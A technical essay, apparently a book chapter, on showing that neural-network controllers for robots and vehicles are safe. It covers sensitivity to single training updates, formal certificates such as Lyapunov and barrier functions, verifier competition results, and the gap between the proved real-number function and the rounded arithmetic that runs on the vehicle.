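For the default Walker2d network, making batches sixteen times larger lowered the range only to 0.13, and the steepest learning-rate decay lowered it only to 0.17.

With the default settings, the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training. The swings shrank as it fell, and the final Walker2d controllers matched the expert with or without averaging. Averaging mattered more when the learning rate stayed constant, and with 500 recordings the final transformer then scored 0.60 without averaging and 0.97 with it.

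Averaging weights, however, produces a new controller that may never have existed during training. Its quality depends on the region between the original weights. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tested controllers on the straight line between two others with similar returns. If both came from the same training run, the ones in between usually worked too. If they came from separate runs, the line often crossed wide regions of low return. These results give some support for averaging weights within one run, but averaging two good controllers can still produce a bad one.

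### Returns after one more update

Rahn and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, where the training curve shows the return itself. They proposed also judging a controller by its neighbours, the controllers that one more update could produce. From one set of weights, they compute many alternative next updates using different random batches, then run each resulting controller. The returns form the post-update return distribution. For the car, suppose that updates move θ by up to 0.06. From θ = 0.7 every neighbour is stable, but from θ = 0.25 some neighbours fall below 0.2 and diverge. The car stays in its lane with either starting weight, so ordinary tests might not reveal the difference.

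The study covered 600 controllers for the simulated Ant, 200 from each of three common training algorithms, with 1,000 separate updates per controller. Controllers with about the same average return differed greatly in how much their return varied across updates. For some controllers, up to about 10 per cent of single updates cut the return to less than half of its most common value.

Rahn and colleagues then compared successful and failing neighbours of the same controller step by step. The two usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The two-legged robot then fell, which ended the run. HalfCheetah, a running robot whose runs do not end early, got stuck and only sometimes recovered. In a one-legged hopping task, the controller with the riskier neighbourhood had a curved gait that was less stable than the other controller's upright gait,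 though sometimes faster.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to narrow this distribution. Finding it during training takes a lot of computation, so they used a substitute. They replaced PPO's usual critic, which predicts the return, with one that predicts the whole distribution of possible returns, and made PPO penalise states where that distribution has heavy tails (high kurtosis) or is lopsided (skewness). The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update, averaged over ten training runs. The first column of numbers instead gives the correlation between the critic's values and the actual returns after an update under plain PPO.

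| Task | Critic correlation | PPO | PPO, rejecting risky updates | New critic, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

On Walker2D the kurtosis penalty cut the spread by 75 per cent at a similar return. On HalfCheetah it widened the spread by 56 per cent, and every other alternative to plain PPO widened it too. Jabs and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which already tracked the returns fairly well on HalfCheetah and so left little for the penalty to correct. Their explanation fits the direction of the results, but the results cover only four tasks, and the size of the benefit does not closely follow the correlation between the critic's estimates and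 the returns. Ant and Hopper have nearly the same correlation, yet the spread fell by 27 per cent on one and 75 per cent on the other. An engineer working on a new task would have to measure whether the penalty helped.

### Fractal landscapes

Plotting the return against the weights gives a landscape that training is meant to climb. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) explain how this landscape can be fractal, meaning jagged at every magnification.

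Take two controllers whose weights differ by a small amount δ. Their rollouts start together and separate, and in an unstable or chaotic closed loop the gap grows like δe^(λt). The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearby rollouts diverge. If the states stay within bounds, the gap reaches its full size, say 1, after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. From then on the two rollouts may collect quite different rewards. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so that a reward at step t counts γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. By the time the rollouts have separated, the discount has shrunk to

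γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^α, where α = -ln(γ)/λ

so the two returns can differ by an amount of order δ^α. If α is below 1, this shrinks more slowly than δ itself. The slope between the two controllers, δ^α/δ, then grows without limit as they move closer together, and the return has no derivative. With the common choice γ = 0.99, it is enough for gaps to grow by slightly more than 1 per cent per step. If they double at every step, α is about 0.0145. A change in the weights one millionth the size can then still have 82 per cent of the effect on the return.

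Wang, Herbert and Gao estimated the roughness of three simulated tasks by drawing random weights around a point and measuring how quickly the variation in return shrank as the weights moved closer together. The landscape was smooth for an inverted pendulum but rough for a hopping robot and for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at one joint. For the acrobot, they found a scaling exponent of α ≈ 0.43 at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so making a change in the weights a hundred times smaller makes its effect on the return only about seven times smaller.

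These results come from randomly drawn weights rather than trained controllers. Wang, Herbert and Gao themselves point out that the return is provably smooth if the rollout has a fixed length and the plant's equations are differentiable. A real test always has a fixed length, so strictly speaking its landscape only looks fractal. The slope may still be so steep that it can't be used to predict the return beyond a tiny distance, and the return can be discontinuous where feet meet the ground.

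Random actions can hide the roughness. The loss that Metz and colleagues measured on Ant varied smoothly with the weights when averaged over many random runs. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that landscapes were noisy with few samples but well-behaved with many. Sampling noise does not explain the Walker2d map, though, because the controllers and physics were deterministic and every controller started from the same 20 positions.

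### The argument for verifying exact weights

These findings support an argument with three premises.

1. The training loss does not determine whether the closed loop is safe.
2. A small update can change the safety of the closed loop without a visible change in the loss.
3. Evidence about one set of weights does not carry over to another set without a proved bound on the difference.

Evidence that a controller is safe must be about the exact, frozen weights that will run the plant, and engineers must gather new evidence whenever those weights change.

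The first premise means that a low loss is not evidence of safety. The second means that testing one checkpoint thoroughly does not justify accepting later ones just because the loss has not changed. The conclusion rests on the third premise and holds even if most updates are safe, because nobody can tell which ones are dangerous without examining the new weights.

### Training on the return itself

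The first premise is hardest to deny for imitation learning, where the evidence includes tests on physical robots. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares four imitation models on a low-cost robot arm. Training on more recorded episodes lowered the action error on unseen episodes and raised the success rate. One model succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after training on 12 episodes and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. But among checkpoints trained on the same episodes, lower error no longer went with more success, which suggests that the error mostly reflected how much data the model had seen.

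Validation loss can even rise while a controller gets better at its task. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a case study of robotic chess, a model trained on 100 simulated demonstrations had its lowest validation loss after about 2,000 updates, when its success rate was zero. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled but the success rate had risen to 10 per cent, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have meant choosing a worse controller.

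Reinforcement learning has this problem too, even though it measures the return directly, because its updates optimize a surrogate objective, a formula that estimates from recent rollouts how the return would change. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* found that the surrogate and the true reward roughly agreed early in training but could diverge later. For PPO, the 2018 study repeatedly found update directions that lowered the true reward, even with many samples.

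One can also check the return before accepting an update. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2025) run the old and new controllers several times and keep the new one only if its average return is at least as high. Two variants also try a blend of the old and new weights. They prove that, with enough rollouts, an accepted update is unlikely to lower the true average return by more than a chosen tolerance. For returns between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1, 1,000 updates and 95 per cent confidence, their worst-case formula requires about 2,100 rollouts per controller at each update. They used five in most of their experiments. The results were mixed. With blending, the DDPG algorithm's final return on HalfCheetah rose from 576 to 1,138, but PPO's fell from 97 to -1,004.

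Even a perfectly measured return may not reflect safety. Suppose the car's reward is -x² and its safety requirement is that x stays between -1.5 and 1.5 metres. A controller that holds the car 10 cm off centre for 1,000 steps has a return of -10. Another that keeps the car exactly in the middle except for one step at 2 metres has a return of -4. The second controller has the higher return but violates the safety requirement. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) write in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* that controllers with high returns often produce jerky, rapidly oscillating actions, which wear out a physical robot's actuators, cause vibration and may be unsafe.

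In reinforcement learning, neither the training loss nor the average return determines whether a controller is safe. Designers can test a controller's weights by holding them fixed, running the controller many times, and scoring the runs against the safety requirement itself. These tests provide the kind of evidence needed to show safety, and the training curve adds nothing to it.

### Calmer training

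Averaging and large batches reduce the swings, and other methods also help. In the chess study, one checkpoint from training with 10,000 demonstrations succeeded in 29 per cent of trials. Continuing from it for the last tenth of the updates, while the learning rate fell to zero, raised this to 60 per cent. The same number of updates at a constant rate raised it to 49 per cent.

The choice of training algorithm matters too. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far one can randomly shift a controller's weights before half of 64 shifted copies fail at the task. Controllers trained with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights instead of computing derivatives, tolerated shifts 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO, depending on the threshold for success. Block and colleagues add that the swings seem milder when the learner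 can collect new data during training, though they base this on a small informal test.

All this is good reason to train carefully, but it doesn't refute the premise that a small update can change safety. Averaging reduced the range on Walker2d to 0.03 without eliminating it, and barely helped on HalfCheetah. That 0.03 is also an average over 20 starting positions, so a fall from one of them could go unnoticed. The distance at which half of the copies fail is useful for comparing algorithms, but it isn't enough to justify putting a controller in a car. Random shifts will also rarely be in the worst direction.

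It is much less certain how often the premise matters in practice. The experiments on single updates all ran in simulation and measured reward, not accidents. The two are related on Walker2d, where a collapse in reward often means the robot fell, but on HalfCheetah the robot only got stuck. The robot-arm trials were physical, but they counted completed tasks rather than injuries. Nobody has measured how often one more update makes a safe vehicle dangerous, and it may be very rare for a smooth, strongly stabilised plant.

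### Judging the finished controller by itself

Another objection is that the training history doesn't matter, because the closed loop depends only on the finished weights. For example, Lu and Chen's humanoid robot stayed upright in all fourteen trials, although extreme gradients persisted throughout training runs of the same kind.

This is correct, and it shows that a controller from an unstable training run can itself be stable, though people may conclude otherwise from this research. It does not affect the third premise. If behaviour depends only on the finished weights, then evidence about behaviour has to come from those weights, and a test of an earlier checkpoint is evidence about a different function. Engineers can still use the training history to judge how cautious to be about a replacement. An untested update is riskier when a tenth of the controller's neighbours fail than when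 they all work.

The car easily satisfies the third premise's exception for a proved bound. Its closed loop is stable for every θ between 0.2 and 2.2, so a proof of stability at θ = 0.25 covers any update that moves the weight by less than 0.05. For example, an update to 0.21 needs no new proof, but an update to 0.19 falls outside the bound.

For a neural network, such a bound may be too narrow to be useful. Suppose engineers use a single limit on how steeply the reward can change to guarantee that a Walker2d controller loses no more than 0.01 of its reward. Block and colleagues found slopes of at least 20,000, so a limit that holds in that region must be at least that high. The guarantee would then cover changes of at most 0.01/20,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, in the weights taken together. At the learning rate they used, one update can move a single weight by about 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times as far. A proof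 that uses the structure of the plant might do better, as it does for the car, but engineers would first have to construct one.

Engineers need to renew the safety evidence after any change to a controller's weights, unless they can show that the old evidence still applies. Such changes include a few extra updates on new data, averaging, and compression to fit a smaller processor. The same applies when engineers switch to a better-scoring checkpoint, whose score may be high partly because they selected it for its score. A controller that keeps learning in operation never has frozen weights, so it needs another kind of protection. When renewing the evidence, engineers can reuse the requirements, the plant model and the test scenarios, but they have to run the tests and check the proofs again on the new weights.

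## Proving that a controller keeps the system safe

Once the weights are frozen, engineers can try to prove that the closed loop is safe from every starting state in a region. The region contains infinitely many states, so a program has to reason about whole sets of them instead of checking them one at a time.

A safety proof has to use the plant's equation, because a bound on the network's outputs alone does not ensure that the car stays on the road. In the lane-keeping car, the equation is x' = 1.2x + u, where x is the current error and x' is the error at the next step. The controller u = -0.7x halves the error at every step, while u = 0.7x multiplies it by 1.9. For x between -1 and 1, both controllers produce actions between -0.7 and 0.7, so they either both satisfy a limit on the size of the action or both violate it.

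### Reachable sets

A proof can include the plant by following a set of states through the closed loop. Let X₀ be the set of starting states and g be the closed-loop rule that takes each state to the next. The reachable set X₁ contains g(x) for every x in X₀, X₂ contains g(x) for every x in X₁, and so on. The controller is safe for T steps if none of the sets up to X_T contains an unsafe state. For the car with θ = 0.7, the interval [-1, 1] becomes [-0.5, 0.5], then [-0.25, 0.25].

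When a neural network is in the control loop, the exact set of states the system can reach is usually too complicated to compute. Verifiers instead compute a simpler, larger set that contains it, often a box, which gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set, so the method is sound. If the larger set does contain an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the exact set may not include that state.

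The excess can grow quickly. In the car example, 1.2x lies in [-1.2, 1.2] and u in [-0.7, 0.7]. Adding these intervals gives [-1.9, 1.9], although the true set is [-0.5, 0.5], because the addition treats the x in the plant and the x in the controller as if they could differ. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) call this the dependency problem in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. After ten steps, adding intervals allows errors of up to 613 metres when the true maximum is a millimetre. Sets more elaborate than intervals reduce the dependency problem. For spacecraft guidance, Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, approximate the closed loop's motion with high-order polynomials and split the set of states automatically to keep the polynomials accurate.

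A physical plant also moves between controller updates, so a verifier has to enclose the states it passes through between them. The result normally covers only T steps, but if the set of reachable states at one step fits inside the set at the previous step, the result extends to all later steps. For the car, [-0.5, 0.5] fits inside [-1, 1], so checking one step is enough.

### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction

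A certificate replaces the long calculation with a condition on a single step. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, comparable to its energy. It must be zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must satisfy

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x)

for some κ greater than 0, at every x in a region that the closed loop never leaves. V then shrinks by at least the fraction κ at each step, so the state approaches the target.

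For the car, take V = x². The next state is (1.2 - θ)x, so V(x') = (1.2 - θ)²V(x). At θ = 0.7 the multiplier is 0.25, and the condition holds with κ = 0.75. The condition holds for some positive κ whenever (1.2 - θ)² < 1, which means 0.2 < θ < 2.2, so the same V proves stability for every weight in that interval. The proof doesn't require calculating the state after t steps, so the method also works for plants whose equations nobody can solve. For a plant that moves continuously with velocity f, the condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ -κV(x), where ∇V is the vector of V's derivatives.

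A barrier function h proves safety instead. It is zero or positive on the set of states the system may occupy and negative outside. In continuous time it must satisfy

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ -αh(x)

for some α greater than 0, wherever h(x) ≥ 0. At the edge of the set h is zero, so the condition does not let it fall any further, and the state cannot cross. For a plant that moves in steps, the counterpart is h(x') ≥ (1 - α)h(x), with α between 0 and 1. If the car must stay within 1.5 metres of the middle, let h = 2.25 - x². Whenever 1.2 - θ is between -1 and 1, h never decreases. This proof includes θ = 0.2, where the Lyapunov condition fails. Engineers can also use barrier functions to correct actions during operation, which is a separate technique.

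Contraction compares two runs of the same closed loop. It requires

d(g(x), g(y)) ≤ ρ d(x, y)

for some ρ less than 1, where d is a distance whose scale may vary from place to place. Two cars that start at x and y are (1.2 - θ)(x - y) apart after one step, so θ = 0.7 halves the gap. This helps when the target moves. For a suitable class of plants, Harapanahalli and colleagues follow a planned state x_p and planned action u_p with

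u = π(x) - π(x_p) + u_p

For the car, the distance from the plan then shrinks by the factor 1.2 - θ, wherever the plan leads.

### Bounding, checking and splitting

Each of these conditions is an inequality that must hold at every state in a region. Li and colleagues show how to prove such inequalities with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that accepts any function built from a list of supported operations. It can therefore treat the network, the plant and the certificate as one formula.

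The main difficulty is the network's nonlinear parts, most commonly ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z lies between a and b, with a negative and b positive, two straight lines enclose the function:

sz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z - a)/(b - a)

where s is any slope from 0 to 1. If a and b have the same sign, ReLU is itself a straight line on that interval and the bound is exact. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each operation with such lines, until it has a linear bound in terms of the original state. This takes about as long as computing a gradient.

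The car's controller u = -0.7x is equivalent to a network with two ReLUs, u = 0.7 ReLU(-x) - 0.7 ReLU(x). Suppose the verifier must prove that V = x² decreases on the box [-1, 1].

1. **Bound the output.** With s = 0.5, the lines give -0.7x - 0.35 ≤ u ≤ -0.7x + 0.35. Adding 1.2x puts the next state between 0.5x - 0.35 and 0.5x + 0.35, and so within [-0.85, 0.85]. Because the bounds keep x as a symbol, they are much tighter than the [-1.9, 1.9] from adding intervals, and they already prove that the car stays in the box.
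2. **Check the condition.** V(x) - V(x') must be positive. On this box V(x) can be as low as 0 and the bound on V(x') is 0.85², so the certified minimum is -0.7225. That proves nothing.
3. **Split the box.** On [0, 1] both ReLUs are straight lines, so the verifier obtains x' = 0.5x exactly. Only the squares still need approximate bounds.
4. **Repeat** on every box that remains unproved.

The table shows the right-hand half, with a tangent line as the lower bound for V(x) and a chord as the upper bound for V(x'). The left-hand half is its mirror image.

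| Box | Certified minimum of V(x) - V(x') | True minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | -0.25 | 0 | split |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.125 | 0.1875 | proved |
| [0, 0.5] | -0.0625 | 0 | split |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.031 | 0.047 | proved |
| [0, 0.25] | -0.016 | 0 | split |

The box that touches zero never passes, because V does not decrease at the target. One remedy is to let V rise by a small amount, such as a millionth. The box [0, 1/512] then passes, but the proof shows only that the car gets very close to the middle. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) instead cuts out a small ball around the target and proves stability inside it separately, using a linear approximation of the closed loop.

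The verifier accepts only boxes, but the region where a controller works is rarely a box. Li and colleagues therefore check a weaker condition at every state x in the box: either V(x) is at least some limit ρ, or V decreases by the fraction κ and the next state is still in the box. If V starts below ρ, it therefore stays below ρ. With the earlier steering limit of 0.4 metres per step, the car cannot return from 2 metres or more, so V cannot decrease throughout the box [-3, 3]. With ρ = 3.9, the weaker condition holds, and it proves that the car returns from anywhere within about 1.97 metres.

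In practice, the program first uses gradient descent to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds over the whole box, and if the bounds are inconclusive, it starts splitting the box. It can cut the longest side or the side that most affects the bound. This choice matters because halving every side of a box with n dimensions gives 2ⁿ boxes, which is 4 for two state variables and 4,096 for twelve. If time runs out, the program reports "unknown".

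### Training the controller and certificate together

The check can fail because the certificate is wrong, even when the controller is fine. Take a closed loop with two state variables in which x becomes 0.5x + 2y and y becomes 0.5y at each step. It is stable, since y shrinks to zero and x then does too. But V = x² + y² rises from 1 to 4.25 in the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5). The function x² + 10y² does decrease from every state except the target. Such weights are too hard to guess for a nonlinear plant with ten variables, so researchers make V a neural network and train it together with the controller.

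Counterexample-guided training alternates between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts both networks until the certificate condition holds at a set of sample states. The falsifier searches for a state that violates the condition and adds it to the set. With θ = 0.1 and V = x², for example, the falsifier might return x = 1, where V rises from 1 to 1.21. The derivative of this violation with respect to θ is -2.2, so training raises θ. Once θ is above 0.2, no violations remain, and a verifier can attempt the proof.

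Li and colleagues warn that this procedure needs careful initial weights and can produce networks that are hard to verify, even when it finds no counterexample. Certified training addresses this by using the verifier's bounds. The bounds are differentiable with respect to the weights, so the program can divide the region into boxes and train on a penalty for every box whose certified minimum is below zero. It splits a box if training cannot raise the bound there. On a two-dimensional quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the resulting model took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. Harapanahalli and colleagues used a related method on a quadrotor model with ten state variables, and obtained a controller, a distance function and a verified contraction region in under ten minutes. Their check involves 1,024 matrices, where the obvious method would need more than 10³⁰.

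### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining a controller that has failed verification changes the whole controller and may create new failures. Forbidding only the action that led directly to the unsafe state is often too late, since a car that is already going too fast will hit an obstacle however hard it brakes. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) describe ReachECO, a method that considers earlier actions.

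ReachECO repairs controllers that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each. It computes reachable sets forwards until some box of states fails, then searches for other safe actions from that box. If there are none, it goes back one step and searches for a continuation one step longer. Repairs for different failures can require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for a single assignment that satisfies them all. The forward calculation then resumes from the earliest step affected. All other cells keep their original actions.

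Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers for adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a safe distance. Their calculation reached a fixed point, so the proofs hold for unlimited time. When the method was given the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, repair and verification took about 2 seconds and changed 8 per cent of the cells. When it was given only the definition of a collision, they took 19 seconds and changed 13 per cent. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller until it passed verification changed 97 per cent. The repaired controllers also earned a higher average reward than the originals, 3,861 compared with 2,434.

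In another task, a simulated car had no unsafe run in 1,000 rollouts, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and made the controller provably safe. The sampled runs almost never visited several of the changed regions. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the rollouts had missed a rare failure or the verifier's sets were too large. In the second case, a repair can change behaviour that was already safe.

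### What verifiers can prove now

The best common comparison of verifiers is an annual friendly competition in which research groups run their tools on the same closed loops and the same computer. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had twelve benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach extends the bounds of α,β-CROWN to continuous-time plants.

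| Task | State variables | Layers × neurons | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s, JuliaReach failed |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | all four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
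| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 58 min, JuliaReach inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | no tool proved it |

Run times depend heavily on the method and on how the network was trained. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds on the same-sized one trained on whole sets of states. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting region into 1,024 pieces.

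The tools also disprove safety claims quickly. Three of them each took less than 7 seconds to find that an airplane controller with twelve state variables leaves its safe set within 2 seconds of simulated time.

The docking controller looks safe in simulation, but CORA's reachable set grows too large to be useful for proving it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the target by a nonlinear formula. Verifying a controller that balances a pole on a cart is also difficult, apparently because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds covered. Only CORA verified this controller, and only after the starting ranges were each reduced to 40 per cent of their original width, which leaves under 3 per cent of the original volume of starting states.

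None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the longest run that any tool proved safe lasts 20 seconds. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on one double-pendulum task from 40 minutes to 14. Kresse and colleagues have since certified three repaired controllers on a docking task from the competition, but these are cell-based controllers, so the competition's own network remains unproved. The state of the humanoid robot in the clipping experiments includes at least 58 joint angles and speeds, far more variables than any system in the table has.

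### Safety for unlimited time

A guarantee for 5 seconds is of little use to a driver on a two-hour trip. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, presented a way round this in 2024, called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them. For the lane-keeping car, an envelope might permit any action that keeps the next state within 1.5 metres of the middle:

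-1.5 - 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 1.5 - 1.2x

If the car starts within 1.5 metres and every action obeys this rule, then by induction it always stays within that distance. This proof does not depend on the network, so an ordinary check on outputs can complete the argument by showing that the network's output satisfies the two inequalities for every x between -1.5 and 1.5. The check is useful here because its limits come from a proof about the plant, whereas the limits at the start of this section had nothing to do with the plant.

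The envelope proof is the hard part for realistic plants. Teuber and colleagues write it in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations, and check it with a theorem prover. In their cruise-control example, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only when the distance and speed satisfy certain formulas. A second program converts the envelope into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. This condition is usually nonlinear and has many cases, so they built Mosaic, a tool that splits it into pieces existing network verifiers can handle. On an aircraft problem, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, where simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion.

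Teuber and colleagues examined neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLUs and is used after a particular previous advisory. They checked eight of these networks for cases where the other aircraft flies level. They proved two safe, in about 20 minutes each, and found the other six unsafe. In one case, a pilot already told to climb is then told to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The two safe networks also failed when the other aircraft was climbing or descending, and the analysis did not cover the advisory "clear of conflict".

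The method requires an envelope of actions already proved safe, and it can reject a safe network whose actions fall outside that envelope. But it finds failures that average performance hides. One test controller, for steering an airship, was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, yet it performed very well in trials because they rarely included dangerous gusts of wind.

### What the theorem assumes

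A correct proof about a closed loop supports a conclusion about a real vehicle only with four premises.

1. The plant moves as the model says.
2. The controller receives the state that the proof assumes.
3. The proved property is the one that matters.
4. The system starts inside the region that the proof covers.

The vehicle must also run the exact weights that the engineers verified, and its processor's rounding must not invalidate the proof.

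The plant model is often the weakest premise of a safety proof. Hu and colleagues estimate the plant's equations from recorded data, assuming that engineers know a list of functions, such as x² or sin x, whose weighted sum gives the true motion. Extra functions on the list do no harm, but if a needed one is missing, the theorem applies to a different plant from the real one. The model also includes other road users. The cruise-control envelope assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so its proof does not cover a driver who brakes. Controller timing matters too. In the ARCH competition, three tools proved a pendulum controller safe with an action every 0.05 seconds, while immrax, which assumes that the controller acts continuously, found that the same network fails.

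Defenders of formal proof can reply that a theorem need not assume a perfect model, because it can include every disturbance up to a stated size. Li and colleagues give a condition for this. If w is the disturbance, V must satisfy

V(x') ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ(w) never exceeds a known limit v. The state then stays in the region where V is at most ρ, provided that ρ is at least v/κ. Suppose gusts can push the car by up to 0.2 metres per step. With θ = 0.7, x' = 0.5x + w, and V = x² satisfies the condition with κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w². This gives ρ = 0.16, so a car that starts within 0.4 metres of the middle stays there.

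The reply is right, but with this protection the car no longer provably returns to the middle. Choosing κ = 0.25 and ψ(w) = 1.5w² is also valid but gives a looser bound of 0.49 metres on the car's distance from the middle. With steering limited to 0.4 metres per step, gusts of 0.2 metres halve the distance from which the car is guaranteed to return, from 2 metres to 1, and gusts of 0.4 metres leave no such distance. These figures assume the worst gust at every step, which may never happen. The disturbance also adds dimensions to the boxes that the verifier must split. If engineers assume a low gust limit to avoid these drawbacks, the theorem does not cover stronger gusts.

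Errors in the state estimate affect the car in the same way as gusts. If the sensors report x + e, the controller applies -θ(x + e), and the next state is (1.2 - θ)x - θe. An error of up to 0.3 metres is therefore equivalent to a gust of up to 0.3θ. With θ = 0.7, the car stays within 0.42 metres. With θ = 2, which is also stable, it is only guaranteed to stay within 3 metres. Both figures require a proved limit on e in all conditions, and there is no useful limit if the scanner can fail to detect a glass door.

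The choice of specification can determine whether a controller is proved safe. The competition has two double-pendulum controllers, labelled "less robust" and "more robust". The less robust controller had to keep every state variable between -1.7 and 2, while the more robust one had a tighter range of -1.5 to 1.5. Two tools proved that the less robust controller met its specification, and three showed that the more robust one violated its own. Because the ranges differed, these results do not show which controller is better.

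The starting region is easy to overlook because every benchmark supplies one. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor safe from the full region, where positions and speeds vary by up to 0.4 either way, but it succeeded when the limit was 0.004. A drone restarting its controller after a gust would rarely be within the smaller limit. A proof over a fixed time establishes safety beyond that time only if the last reachable set lies inside the starting region or another region already proved safe.

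### Controllers that steer by camera

All the proofs so far concern controllers that receive a few numbers, such as distances and speeds. A controller that receives images is much harder to verify. A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 inputs, and splitting each pixel's range in half would produce 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ boxes. Most of those boxes contain only noise that no camera would record, but no simple formula separates them from real scenes. As with the glass door, the proof also needs a model of what the sensor receives in each state.

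*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a second neural network, a generator trained on real images labelled with the state in which they were taken. The generator produces an image from the state and a few random numbers that represent lighting and other variation. The verifier can then work with the state and these numbers instead of thousands of independently varying pixels. The theorem assumes that for every image the real camera could produce, the generator can produce one within a distance ε of it.

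Verifying every starting state would still take too long, so Ma and colleagues draw N of them at random and compute the reachable set from each, for all values of the generator's random numbers. If the verifier proves a fraction p of them safe, then with confidence 1 - δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

p - √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

If the verifier proves all of 1,000 starting states safe, then with 95 per cent confidence at least 95.7 per cent of starts are safe. With 10,000 states, the bound rises to 98.6 per cent. Guaranteeing at most one unsafe start in a million would require proving about 1.8 trillion states safe. The guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps and assumes that the car's equations of motion are known. Engineers can compare the generator with the images they have collected, but this cannot establish ε for weather or lighting that nobody has recorded.

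## When the proof and the deployed arithmetic differ

The proofs in the last section treat the controller as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited digits. But a processor keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the program that steers the car computes a slightly different function from the one in the theorem. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this the implementation gap and say that most publications on network verification implicitly assume that a guarantee proved for the real-number function also holds for the program.

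### Three versions of one controller

People use the word "network" for three different objects. The first is a mathematical function over real numbers, which is what most verifiers analyse. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, counts α,β-CROWN and CORA among these verifiers. The second is the trained file, which stores the weights and a list of operations, often in the ONNX exchange format. The third is the program that a compiler builds from that file for the vehicle's chip. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, warn that engineers can prove a property of one object while the vehicle runs another.

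The ONNX file does not record the order of additions, which affects the rounded sum. Cordeiro and colleagues also found that the ONNX documentation gave no mathematical definition of convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks. Converting a network to ONNX can also introduce mistakes, such as a different convention for padding the edges of an image, and the verifier then returns a valid certificate for the wrong computation.

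The compiler may also merge layers, lower the precision or replace one algorithm with another. NVIDIA's compiler, TensorRT, times several implementations of each operation and keeps the fastest combination. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* documentation explains that when two timings are close, system noise can determine which implementation is chosen, so repeated builds from one file typically do not give bit-identical results. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics*, the compiled program also works by default only on the type of device where it was built, and the company's vehicle operating system does not support the option that relaxes this restriction. Engineers who test a build on a workstation are therefore testing a different program from the one in the car.

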